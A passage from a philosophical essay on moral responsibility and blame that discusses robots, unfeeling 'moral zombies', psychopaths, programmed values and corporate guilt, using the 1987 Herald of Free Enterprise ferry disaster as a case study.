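If Collins's premise means that hardly anyone holds machines blameworthy, the surveys count heavily against it, at least for blame as people understand it when they fill in a questionnaire. They do not show that machines *are* blameworthy. Medieval courts put pigs on trial, and nobody now takes this as evidence that the pigs were guilty. Stuart and Kneer make no such inference from their results, and Kneer and Christen take it to be uncontroversial among theorists that holding machines morally responsible makes no sense. (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte have since given them some controversy.)

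Stuart and Kneer suspect that people blame robots because of a mistake. We take the intentional stance to predict what a robot will do, and may then start to think that it really has beliefs and goals, and so blame it. To test whether people would stop attributing literal knowledge if they had an alternative, Stuart and Kneer let participants say that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, or that it "knew" in inverted commas, instead of saying that it knew. Participants were no more inclined to prefer these cautious descriptions for the robot than for the human or the company.

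Collins cannot make much use of this diagnosis. She accepts that complex machines pass both tests for agency, so by her own account people need not be mistaken when they say that a machine knows something. Any mistake must lie in inferring "it deserves blame" from "it knew". That inference seems natural for a person or a company, so she has to explain why it fails for a machine. She can no longer argue that people do not make the inference about machines, because many do.

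She would do better to stop appealing to how "we" treat companies and robots, and to argue only that machines are not blameworthy, relying on her arguments about remorse. The surveys would not refute that claim. But the comparison between companies and robots would be somewhat weaker, because it started from a difference in how "we" treat them, and that difference was small in the Jarvis experiment.

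Philosophers who follow Strawson may have to take the surveys more seriously, because he started from the attitudes people have. If people widely and persistently resented machines, his followers would find that hard to dismiss as an error. But the practice he described also includes correcting ourselves when we learn more. A Strawsonian would therefore give less weight to people's first survey answers than to what they would still think of a machine after learning how it works and discussing the case with others.

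Opinions about machines may also be changing. The Jarvis and Lima surveys date from before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when few participants would have had a long conversation with a machine. People who now work with chatbots every day might blame them more readily because chatbots seem to understand, or less readily because they have seen chatbots apologise and then repeat the same mistake. A premise about what "we" do would have to be revised as opinions change, but whether a machine deserves blame should not depend on how many people are used to it.

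## The unfeeling reasoner and the psychopath: which capacity is missing?

Machines differ from people in so many ways that we cannot tell which difference matters for blame just by looking at a robot. Comparing two other cases would help: a being that reasons about right and wrong as we do but feels nothing, and a person who has feelings but does not grasp that anything is wrong. Philosophers have to imagine the first, since nobody has met one. Psychopaths may come close to the second, and psychologists have tested them.

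### Véliz's moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Philosophers use zombies to argue that experience is something beyond the physical body. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) uses them to ask whether a moral agent could lack sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Her moral zombies give to charity, protect the vulnerable, betray their friends and threaten strangers, but never feel pity or guilt.

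Véliz argues that algorithms are not moral agents. Most accounts of moral agency require autonomy, moral responsibility or both. She considers eight meanings that philosophers have given to "autonomy" and finds that most do not help identify moral agents. For example, a tornado moves on its own but is not any kind of agent. The two relevant meanings require a moral agent to govern itself by values that it can reflect on and endorse, and to respond to reasons.

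A zombie appears to do both. But suppose you ask one to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, and it steps off. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason you gave. She makes a similar point about a robot that offers to carry a stranger's shopping. The robot does not know what aching arms feel like and does not care about them, so it responds to the stranger's struggle only as an instruction. At most, its values are "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move us to act morally. She also thinks that we blame people for ill will or neglect, and that a zombie cannot act from good or ill will because it feels nothing.

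A functionalist will ask what the zombie lacks if it does everything a moral agent does. Véliz replies that we may never build such a machine, because we cannot reduce morality to rules. A programmer might tell a machine never to make people cry and then add an exception for vaccinating children, but there would always be another exception he had not thought of. She also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who make and use them will escape blame.

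Neither reply applies to the zombie, because it vaccinates the child whenever a person would and no company is using it to avoid blame. The danger of excusing programmers is a reason to be careful about what we say, not evidence about what a zombie is. Véliz's case therefore rests on her claim that nobody can respond to a moral reason without feeling something.

### Semler's reply

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines philosophers and computer scientists trying to build a robot that is a moral agent without making it conscious. She thinks they could succeed, because none of the four capacities the robot would need depends on feeling.

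An unfeeling reasoner would have to be able to act for reasons, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. We can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything, and a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without longing for it.

The robot would also need moral concepts, and the concept of pain looks like the hardest to have without feeling. Semler admits that a being that had never felt pain would lack part of this concept. But it could still know that people want their pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know what it owes to others.

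Responding to moral reasons takes several steps. Semler imagines a man whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. The man has to recognize this, count it as a reason against going that way, and change his route because of it. People often notice such harms through empathy, but they can also learn of them from a description. Semler thinks it matters only that the man gets the information and acts on it, not how he gets it.

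Semler disagrees most directly with Véliz over moral understanding. She uses Alison Hills's account of it, and argues that the explaining and inferring it involves do not require feeling. We also understand wrongs we have never suffered. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters morally that another person is one, and we can see that it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we cannot imagine what it feels.

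Véliz can answer that all these people have felt *something*. On her view, someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what other pains are like. Semler accepts that her own examples do not rule this out, and that her claim is partly speculative because no known being has moral understanding without any feeling. But she questions how such limited experience could be enough to understand what others feel. If a woman who has sometimes been sad says this is how she understands severe depression, a depressed person may well object.

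Semler's argument is stronger. Véliz gives a good account of how people usually learn why pain matters, but that doesn't rule out other ways of learning it. Véliz's deeper worry is that nothing matters to the zombie. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent can still want others' lives to go well. It is hard to say whether such a desire amounts to caring, but functionalists who attribute desires to companies already accept that a desire need not be felt.

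### Does the unfeeling reasoner deserve blame?

Semler defines a moral agent as one that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions, so she is claiming more than that her robot has duties. She imagines a zombie that harms someone, knows this was wrong, can explain why and offers to compensate the victim. She finds it unclear why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it morally responsible.

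But Semler says more about praise than about resentment. She allows that praise meant to make an agent happy is out of place when the agent feels nothing, although the agent may still be praiseworthy. The same reasoning suggests that it would be out of place to blame the zombie in order to make it feel remorse. Collins thinks that blame seeks felt remorse, and concludes that the zombie is not blameworthy. Semler also concedes that she will not convince people who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. Collins already thinks that an agent can reason morally and have duties without being open to blame, and so can accept most of Semler's argument.

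A distinction that David Shoemaker drew in 2011 makes it easier to see how much Semler has shown. He separates three kinds of responsibility:

- **Attributability:** the action expresses what the agent cares about or is committed to.
- **Answerability:** we can ask the agent to justify the action, because it reflects a judgement about reasons.
- **Accountability:** we can make demands of the agent, and respond with anger or resentment if it ignores them.

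An action can be attributable to someone who is not answerable for it. A father may keep paying the debts of a son who robs him, although he sees no reason to. His payments show what he cares about, but he cannot offer us reasons for them. Semler's zombie is answerable, because it can tell us why it acted and listen to our objections. Its actions are also attributable to it if an unfelt desire can count as caring. Collins, however, is asking about accountability. Shoemaker ties this to the ability to take other people's feelings and interests seriously, and he gives empathy an important part in it.

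Semler distinguishes cognitive empathy, representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, sharing the feeling. Her unfeeling reasoner has only the cognitive kind, and she thinks this provides everything a moral agent needs. Some philosophers disagree and point to psychopaths, who seem good at working out what others feel but do not share it. Semler replies that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that their trouble may come from a wider failure to govern themselves rationally.

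### Can psychopaths tell moral rules from other rules?

Psychopaths can enjoy themselves, get frustrated and make short-term plans, but they show little empathy or guilt. To find out whether they also fail to understand morality, psychologists have borrowed a task designed for children. Most three-year-olds can tell a moral rule from a conventional one. They will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says.

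James Blair gave psychopaths this task in 1995. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were psychiatric hospital patients whom the law classed as having psychopathic disorder, and they struggled to draw the distinction. Surprisingly, this small sample tended to say that breaking *any* rule was wrong, no matter who permitted it (Levy 2014, *Psychopaths and blame*). Blair thought they were exaggerating their respect for rules in the hope of an early release. Other researchers have pointed out that the same answers could mean that psychopaths take all rules to be moral.

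Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task to remove this incentive. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules. The prisoners had to say which half, so they could no longer look virtuous by condemning everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

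Levy thinks this version tests something else, because it asked the prisoners what normal people would consider wrong. An anthropologist can answer that question about a community whose morality she rejects. Telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Levy points out that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, as we would expect if the prisoners were working out how other people use moral words. Prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did somewhat worse.

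Other studies also suggest that we should distinguish what psychopaths know about other people's standards from what they accept themselves. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders how strongly they supported various moral values. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to loyalty, purity or respect for authority. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which some participants said whether they themselves found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy involves differences in both personal judgments and judgments about society's standards.

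None of these studies settles whether psychopaths understand wrongness. Someone who gives little support to preventing harm may not see why harm matters, or may see why and not care. The evidence does make it unlikely that most psychopaths are ignorant of which acts other people condemn.

### Levy's excuse and Talbert's case for blame

Levy argues that we should blame psychopaths much less than other wrongdoers, even if they know the rules, because of what their actions express. Suppose a psychopath lives in a slave-owning society whose members consider it a moral duty to help catch runaways, and he does not bother to help. We would not condemn him, because this rule has no real moral force. Now suppose he breaks a genuine moral rule against hurting people. Levy says the two situations look the same to the psychopath, because in each he has ignored a rule that other people take very seriously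 but that he sees no special reason to follow.

Levy also argues that some psychopaths do not fully understand what a person is. They seem to have difficulty with mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. One prisoner planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, but had no qualifications for any of these jobs. On Levy's view, having long-term plans and projects is part of being a person, and killing a person is especially bad because it cuts them short. Someone who does not grasp this cannot intend that particular harm. One psychopath said he felt no worse about his victims than about squashing a bug. Levy concludes that many psychopaths deserve much less blame, and some perhaps none, although this second argument does not apply to those who successfully carry out long-term plans.

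Matthew Talbert, in contrast, thinks that psychopaths can deserve resentment even if they cannot see that they are doing wrong. A psychopath who robs an old woman can see that he is hurting her, but he treats this as no reason to stop. On Talbert's view, that judgement shows contempt for her, and we resent such contempt. Levy acknowledges a similar argument that draws on T. M. Scanlon and Nomy Arpaly.

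Talbert's argument brings out a weakness in the example of the runaway slave. The psychopath who stays at home has ignored a bad rule, but the one who robs the old woman has ignored the woman herself, and she can explain her anger without mentioning any rule. Levy would reply that the robber has not disregarded a moral reason, because he never recognised her distress as one. That does seem less bad than recognising the reason and setting it aside. But it supports only a milder resentment, since we often resent people for not thinking of us at all.

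If Talbert is right, however, machines are harder to exempt from blame, because a machine might also register someone's pain and give it no weight. To deny that this is contempt, we would have to say, as Véliz does, that contempt must be felt, or else that the machine makes no judgement at all.

### What moral self-awareness implies

Collins holds that an agent is blameworthy only if it can feel that it has done wrong. If some psychopaths cannot feel this, they are not blameworthy on her account, however cruel they are. We could still lock them up and attribute their cruelty to them in Shoemaker's sense. But resenting them would be a mistake, and we would have to take Strawson's objective attitude to them instead.

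Some people will think that this excuses the coldest wrongdoers, and others will find it humane. Psychopaths are not a clean test of Collins's condition, though. If we decide not to blame them, the reason may be that they cannot feel guilt or that they do not understand what is wrong with hurting people. Véliz's view does not separate these explanations either, since she holds that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and that moral emotions may also be necessary. She suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, because people who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

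To isolate guilt, suppose a stroke leaves an accountant unable to feel it but does not otherwise affect her mind. She still believes that stealing is wrong, can explain why to her children, and knows how much losing money upsets people. A year later she steals a client's savings. When the client hears about the stroke, he may accept that stealing was easier for her than it once would have been. But she knew what she was doing to him, could have refrained, and put a new kitchen ahead of his retirement. Those were his reasons for resenting her, and the stroke does not remove them.

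Collins could answer that the client is demanding remorse, which the accountant can no longer give. But the accountant can still admit what she did, pay him back and see that his anger is justified. If the client would be right to stay angry until she did these things, resentment does not depend on her being able to feel guilty. This case seems harder for Collins than the autonomous weapon, because we cannot explain our reaction to the accountant by doubting whether she understands anything.

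Young children raise the opposite problem. A four-year-old who has hit his brother may sob that he was bad. He seems to have at least a simple form of moral self-awareness, and he can probably tell a moral rule from a conventional one, yet we do not resent him as we would an adult. He has a poor grasp of how badly he might have hurt his brother and little control over his temper. His case shows that felt guilt is not enough for blame without those other capacities. This is consistent with Collins's view, which adds moral self-awareness to List and Pettit's conditions.

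The four-year-old is also a difficult case for Semler. She says that toddlers are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts, and that having such concepts probably requires at least the ability to tell moral rules from conventional ones. That explains why a one-year-old is exempt from blame, but not why a four-year-old is. A better explanation is that children gradually become open to blame as their moral understanding and self-control develop. Levy makes a similar allowance for psychopaths, because the traits that excuse them may also vary by degree.

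### A robot with the wrong kind of past

All the candidates so far are capacities. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä observe that arguments against blaming robots usually identify a capacity that robots lack, and that engineers then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that robots have every capacity anyone has asked for, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They argue that these robots might still not be responsible for their actions, because of how they acquired these capacities.

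They rely on a story by Alfred Mele about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that other things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has Beth secretly brainwashed. Beth now has the same values as Ann, enjoys the same long hours and, if she reflects on her life, approves of it for the same reasons. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since they are now alike in all relevant psychological respects, the difference must lie in their histories.

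Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like Beth. On Mele's account, a value is compelled only if the agent cannot get rid of it, and an agent does not authentically hold a value that is compelled in a way the agent did not arrange. A robot may learn a great deal for itself and surprise its makers, but without an initial goal, such as a reward to maximise, it would have no motive to do anything, even learn. Hakli and Mäkelä count this goal as compelled, because the engineers programmed it and the robot cannot get rid of it. They conclude that this undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of that goal.

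The obvious objection is that genes and upbringing program humans too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside causes do not in themselves undermine autonomy and that the *kind* of cause matters. The distinction is reasonable, but they make it harder to use by adding that the cause need not be an agent. Evolution might then compel us as an engineer compels a robot. We were averse to pain before we could control anything about our minds, and few of us could stop caring about it now.

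They might say that people can revise their values more deeply than robots can. They describe a mercenary, raised by a soldier, who starts to doubt his work and becomes a peace activist, and they ask whether we can even imagine a robot doing the same. But the ability to change one's values is a capacity, and they set out to grant robots all the relevant capacities. If a robot could change as much as the mercenary did, it is unclear why its past should still exempt it.

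Beth's story is about hard work, so we need to change it to test what it implies about blame. Suppose the brainwashers also make her ruthless, and the next day she publishes a student's research as her own. When the student finds out what happened to Beth, he will probably direct most of his resentment at the dean. Her history seems to matter, and Collins's condition does not explain his reaction, because Beth may still be able to feel guilty.

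But suppose twenty years have passed. Beth learned about the brainwashing long ago, has often thought about it, and still steals from her students because she likes the advantages. Her current students have a stronger case for resenting her, although the origin of her values has not changed. If, as Mele might insist, she still cannot shed those values, she keeps some excuse, but it comes partly from what she cannot do now. We may also excuse Beth at first because the dean wronged her by destroying the values she had worked out for herself. A new robot has no earlier values for its makers to destroy. Mele extends his account to an agent whom a devil creates with values it cannot shed, but the case for excusing this agent is less obvious than the case for excusing Beth.

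Mele has also considered imaginary adults who have only just come into existence and so have never acted. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) asks whether responsible agents must have a certain kind of history or only need to lack a certain kind. If they must have one, a robot first switched on this morning is not responsible for what it does today, whoever made it. If they only need to lack a history of manipulation, we still have to decide whether building a robot counts as manipulating it.

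A history condition would not help anyone who wants to blame companies but not machines. Hakli and Mäkelä adapted their argument from one Mäkelä made about groups, in which a group's members give it its purpose and its way of making decisions. They think companies are in a worse position than robots, because a robot can eventually act without continuous human control and a company never can. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* also argues against holding a combination of people and robots responsible as a group.

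### What if feeling is itself a function?

Functionalists about consciousness reject the earlier suggestion that the functionalist test leaves out feeling. They think that guilt, like belief, is a state with the right causes and effects, and that feeling guilty is nothing more than being in that state. If they are right, a being with exactly our functional organisation would feel what we feel, so zombies are impossible. Dennett took this view and thought that philosophers who claimed to imagine a zombie had not really done so.

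Functionalism would then survive Collins's argument. She would still be right that a thing can pass the usual tests for agency without being blameworthy, because those tests cover beliefs and desires, not guilt. But the missing condition would be another functional one, so a functionalist could add felt guilt to the list of states and examine a company or a machine for it in the same way.

This would not mean that every machine with functional guilt feels guilty. A state that prompts apologies and better behaviour does only part of what guilt does in people. A man who has betrayed his brother may lie awake over it, enjoy his food less, think of it when he is trying to read, dread seeing his brother, and feel relief when his brother forgives him. A machine could print an apology and change a setting without having a state with any of these effects. Functionalists must say how much of the full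 pattern is needed for feeling, and theories of consciousness give different answers. So Semler's question also remains, because a machine could have her four capacities without being organised like us in every respect.

Functionalism about consciousness has strange consequences. It implies that if the citizens of China used telephones to copy the brain signals of someone who felt guilty, the whole system would feel guilty, even if every citizen was in a good mood. Many philosophers share Block's doubts that it would.

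David Chalmers takes a position in between. He thinks zombies are conceivable, and therefore that feeling is not the same as a function. But he also argues that in the actual world, anything organised as we are would feel as we do. Suppose surgeons replace the brain cells of a man who feels guilty, one at a time, with chips that do the same jobs. He would still sincerely say that he feels terrible. If his guilt faded as the chips went in, he would be completely wrong about his own feelings while reasoning as well as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the guilt would stay. On his view, we could use a functional test to find out whether something feels guilty, even though feeling guilty is not the same as passing the test.

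Feeling may also depend on what a thing is made of. Véliz suggests that only beings with biological bodies may be sentient, since our emotions involve a racing heart, sweat and goose bumps. If so, no arrangement of chips would feel guilt. On Collins's account, whether something could deserve blame would then depend partly on its material, which functionalists say makes no difference to whether it has beliefs.

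If feeling is a function, or always accompanies one, engineers could in principle build a machine that can feel that it has done wrong, and it could then meet Collins's condition. Hakli and Mäkelä would still doubt that the machine was responsible, because engineers had given it that ability.

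## The Herald of Free Enterprise: blaming a company that may feel nothing

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. A British government page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), lists 193 deaths. The official inquiry had confirmed 188 when it reported later in 1987.

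The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun, his superior, had been on the car deck shortly before the ship sailed but did not think closing the doors was his job. The chief officer, who had to make sure someone was there to close them, left for the bridge believing the assistant bosun was on his way. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Under the company's system, he assumed the ship was ready for sea unless somebody told him otherwise, and nobody did.

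Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, found fault at every level of the company, from the crew up to the board. "From top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness," he wrote. The company's ferries had sailed with their doors open at least five times before, and managers who knew about some of these incidents had not warned the other captains. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers on shore had treated the idea as a joke.

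Prosecutors charged the company, P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reports that the case ended after 27 days in court. The prosecutors had to show an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize. The judge objected that none of the defendants had found the danger obvious before the accident. He told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, including the captain, and the prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two.

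The company went free because the individuals did. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the body that recommends reforms to English law, explains that a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. No single person at P&O was responsible for safety, so it was very hard to find someone whose guilt could be attributed to the company. The rule favoured large companies that spread responsibility widely. The Law Commission found only four prosecutions of companies for manslaughter in English legal history, and the only conviction was of a "one-man company".

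### A shortfall of blame

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit uses the disaster to argue that we should hold companies responsible as well as their members. He argues that blaming each person for his or her part is not enough, because members may have excuses that the company lacks. The captain could say that he followed the company's system, which had worked on thousands of crossings. The directors might never have received another captain's request for warning lights. The company could not use either excuse, because it had set up the system and received the request.

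If we reduce each person's blame to allow for such excuses, the total may be less than the wrong seems to call for. Pettit's solution to this "responsibility shortfall" is to hold the company responsible too.

The shortfall would be even clearer if no individual were at fault. In 1979, an Air New Zealand plane flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing everyone on board. Nobody had told the pilot about a change to the route in the plane's autopilot. In the version that philosophers use, nobody had the job of telling him, and other airlines passed on such changes just as informally, so neither the staff on duty nor the people who had designed the system were to blame. Much of this was disputed at the time. If that version is right, we have to blame the airline or nobody.

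The *Herald* is a less clear example, because a court's failure to convict anyone does not show that nobody deserved serious blame. The prosecutors had to prove a particular crime against particular people, but a widow did not need such proof to resent a manager who had laughed at the idea of warning lights. Some of the shortfall in this case may have been in convictions rather than in people who deserved blame.

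A shortfall in blame also does not prove that someone else is to blame. If a landslide had killed 193 people, the harm would have been terrible, but nobody would have been to blame. Pettit needs his argument, that companies meet the conditions for responsibility, to show that P&O, unlike a landslide, could deserve the rest of the blame.

He also argues, on practical grounds, that if we blame only individuals, people can use a company to do harm while arranging things so that none of them is fully responsible. The Law Commission reports a similar concern from critics, who described companies that hired outside laboratories for safety research and then disclaimed responsibility for its quality. These critics thought unscrupulous managers had an interest in decentralising safety.

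Parliament eventually changed the law. Disaster Action's *Corporate Responsibility* describes the *Herald* as the catalyst for the charity's campaign, which contributed to the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. The Act, in force since April 2008, allows a jury to consider how a company's senior managers organised its activities without first finding one of them guilty of manslaughter. Before then, the legal scholar Roper explains, prosecutors could charge a company under health and safety law, but this arguably mislabelled what it had done. Labelling the wrong correctly is a reason to have the offence, but it does not establish whether the company is a fitting target of resentment.

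### Can blame make a company responsible?

Pettit also argues that holding a group responsible can make it more responsible. He compares companies to teenagers whose parents leave them in charge of the house for a weekend. The parents may doubt that the teenagers are quite ready, but say they will hold them responsible for any damage. Knowing this, the teenagers start to think about what might go wrong and to check each other's behaviour. Similarly, a ferry company that expects the public to blame it for an accident may appoint someone to look for dangers and give that person the power to stop a ship.

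The comparison with teenagers shows that blaming a company can be useful, but it makes it harder to say that the company deserves the blame. If the teenagers are not ready, their parents are treating them as more responsible than they are in order to help them improve. A bereaved family may want the ferry company to improve too, but they also think that it wronged them on the night of the accident, whatever it may later become.

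Pettit can answer that he needs the developmental argument only for groups that fall short of full responsibility. For the others, his *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* argues more directly that companies are conversable agents, that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible, and that companies are therefore fit to be held responsible. Roughly, an agent is conversable if we can reason with it and hold it to what it says. A ferry company is conversable in this sense when it tells a regulator that its ships are safe and accepts that a new report proves otherwise.

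The two arguments can also work together over time. Suppose public anger leads a company to create a good safety department, and ten years later the company ignores that department's warnings. The earlier anger may have been premature, but it helped make the company an agent with less excuse for ignoring the warnings.

P&O's internal communications were so poor that warnings did not reach the people who needed them. If we can blame a company only when it is able to respond to moral reasons, then a more chaotic company has a better excuse. The law had already given large companies a similar advantage. One answer is to blame the company for letting the chaos develop when it could have prevented it, just as we blame a drunk driver for getting drunk even if he could no longer steer. This works only if the company was once organised well enough to do better. P&O probably was, because captains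 did write to managers and managers read what they wrote.

### Guilt without a pang

Even if P&O could respond to reasons, some philosophers will say it could not be blameworthy unless it could feel guilty. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, accept part of this objection. They think a full moral agent must be able to act freely, in some relevant sense, and to recognise and act on moral considerations. It must also be "capable of certain reactive attitudes, in particular those of guilt and indignation" (quoted in LeBar 2019). These attitudes have to be its own. P&O's employees may have been ashamed of what the company did, but their shame was not automatically the company's, just as the opinions of A, B and C about the safety guard were not automatically their company's beliefs.

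Björnsson and Hess argue that some companies can meet this requirement, because they can have states that function as guilt and indignation do in people. A person's guilt begins when she recognises that she has done wrong and has no good excuse. It keeps her mind on what she did when she would rather think about something else. It makes her willing to confess, apologise, pay for the damage and put up with the victim's anger, and it changes what she does next time. Because all this is a burden to her, it also gives the victim evidence that she takes the wrong seriously.

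Indignation has a similar effect when somebody else does wrong, leading people to protest, demand an explanation and stand up for a victim even when keeping quiet would be easier. A person who felt guilt but was never indignant on anyone's behalf might just be afraid of getting into trouble. We would suspect someone who was often indignant but never guilty of having one rule for others and another for herself.

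Imagine a ferry company that responds better than P&O did. After a similar accident, its board accepts a finding that the company wronged its passengers by letting ships sail without checking that the doors were shut. The lawyers advise the directors to admit nothing, because an admission could increase the damages. The directors overrule them and tell the families that the company was at fault. They compensate the families without making them sue, put warning lights on every ship's bridge and forbid captains to sail until someone reports that the doors are shut.

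The finding continues to affect the company long after the newspapers stop covering it. Two years later, the board turns down a faster timetable because the crews would have to rush the checks. When a rival company conceals an accident, the board complains publicly and stops sharing a terminal with it, although this costs money.

On a functionalist view, the finding and the procedures that keep it in force are the company's guilt, and its response to the rival is its indignation. No individual needs to feel either emotion. The chairwoman may have voted for the apology reluctantly, and all the directors may since have retired, but the company would still turn down the timetable. If Björnsson and Hess are right, this is enough for the kind of accountability that goes with full moral agency. The families demanded that the company recognise what it had done to them, answer for it and change,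 and it could do all three for the reason that it had wronged them.

We can distinguish sincere corporate apologies from the many insincere ones without asking what the company feels. According to *Corporate Sincerity*, a company is sincere when its statement is meant to express that it values something, and when valuing that thing actually guides the statement. Suppose a second ferry company publishes the same apology because its marketing department has found that apologies protect bookings. Concern for the passengers did not guide that apology, and the company will drop the new checks once bookings recover. The first company apologised against its lawyers' advice, for reasons that continued to shape its timetables.

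Someone may still object that both companies are insincere because neither feels anything. Whether this is right depends on why the pain of guilt matters. If it matters because it makes guilt hard to ignore, a company can have an equivalent, such as a rule that a safety officer must check each new timetable against the finding before it takes effect. If we want wrongdoers to feel bad for its own sake, no rule will be enough.

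The accountant whose stroke left her unable to feel guilt gives Björnsson and Hess some support, since her client still seemed right to resent her. But she is conscious and still has other feelings, so she knows what it is like to fear poverty, whereas the company may have no experiences at all.

### A Kantian ferry company

Hess has also argued that companies can meet the demands of Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, in which reason matters more than feeling. In its simplest form, Kant's test is whether you could want everyone to act on the principle you are acting on. He also thought we must never treat people merely as means to our own purposes.

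In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, Hess (2018) sets out three increasingly demanding versions of Kantian moral agency and argues that companies can meet them all without consciousness. The least demanding version requires a company to act on principles that everyone could follow and to treat humanity as an end in itself. A ferry company would fail if it saved ten minutes on each crossing by exposing passengers to a risk they didn't know about. It could meet this standard by adopting a rule that no ship sails until somebody has checked the doors.

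In the next version, the company must also give its principles to itself, treat its own "humanity" as an end, and act out of respect for the moral law. For example, it might adopt the rule about the doors before any regulator required it, and follow it even on a night when no inspector could discover a breach. Treating its humanity as an end might mean protecting its ability to make reasoned decisions, perhaps by refusing a takeover by a buyer who would override its safety rules.

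A critic may object that a moral agent needs empathy as well as reason. Hess replies that, to the extent that this is true, companies can use information and insights that come from empathy. Suppose a steward's empathy helps her notice that elderly passengers are frightened by the steep stairs during an emergency drill. She reports this, and the company uses what she learned to change the drill.

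Hess's argument makes it easier to believe that companies can have moral duties, but it doesn't settle whether they can deserve resentment. Collins already accepts that companies have duties, and she could accept everything in Hess's three versions. To show that companies can also be blamed, Hess needs the argument about guilt and indignation that she made with Björnsson. If a company can use its steward's empathy, as in Hess's argument, perhaps it can also use the steward's guilt, which would bring the company's own guilt closer to guilt that is felt.

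### Does the company have a mind at all?

Matthew Baddorf argues that groups have no minds because they lack consciousness, so he would reject the argument at a step before guilt. He concludes that companies cannot be accountable in Shoemaker's sense, which is tied to anger.

Baddorf's reason comes from philosophers who think that conscious experience gives thoughts their intentionality, meaning that they are about something. A captain's belief that the doors are shut, for example, is about the doors. Most of the captain's beliefs are unconscious at any moment, but on this view they count as his because they are connected in the right way to experiences he has or could have. A company has no experiences for its files to be connected to. Its records are about the doors only in the sense that a well-informed observer would interpret them that way.

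Baddorf thinks this is not enough for anger. When we confront someone, we assume that she meant something by what she did, whether or not we interpret her that way. If the company's contempt for its passengers existed only in our interpretation, we would be angry about something we had partly supplied.

One reply uses Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, who has a poor memory and writes addresses in a notebook, which he consults as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind. If paper can hold Otto's beliefs because of its connection to his conscious life, perhaps a ferry company's files can hold beliefs because of their connection to its employees' conscious lives. But Baddorf can accept that the files are part of a mind and still deny that the mind is the company's. If twenty employees rely on the same office calendar,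 it may hold part of each employee's memory, but that does not show that the company has a mind of its own.

A functionalist has a better reply, that the company's records do not need an interpreter to have effects. A request for warning lights sat unanswered in P&O's files, and the ferries kept sailing without them whether or not anybody described this as indifference. If the same states would have had the same effects with nobody watching, it seems wrong to say that the observer supplied them. Baddorf will say that having effects is not the same as being about something. The dispute is then about whether meaning comes from consciousness, rather than about companies, and anyone who is unsure about that should also be unsure about Baddorf's conclusion.

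Amy Sepinwall's objection relies less on philosophy of mind and ties blame to emotion. Even if a company has beliefs and goals, she argues, it is a fitting target of blame only if it has the emotional capacities that blame calls on. Shoemaker reached a similar conclusion about angry blame. On this view, the imaginary ferry company's good conduct does not make it a fitting target, because it cannot be moved by the families' anger.

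Björnsson and Hess can say that the company was moved, because the families' anger led it to look at what it had done and to change. Sepinwall can reply that a dam also responds to pressure. The comparison is unfair, because the company responded to the reasons the families gave and would have responded differently if they had been mistaken about the facts. Both sides can agree that people who blame a wrongdoer want more than a change in behaviour. They disagree about whether responding to the right reasons is enough, or whether the wrongdoer also has to feel something.

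### Zombies and bluffing

Leffler, in *Zombies Incorporated* (2023), reaches a similar conclusion about corporate minds by looking at how we may treat companies. He calls something a standard agent if it has the same type of psychology as a human being. We owe standard agents a kind of moral concern that includes respecting their autonomy, caring about their welfare and not punishing them too harshly. But we do not owe companies this kind of concern, so they are not standard agents.

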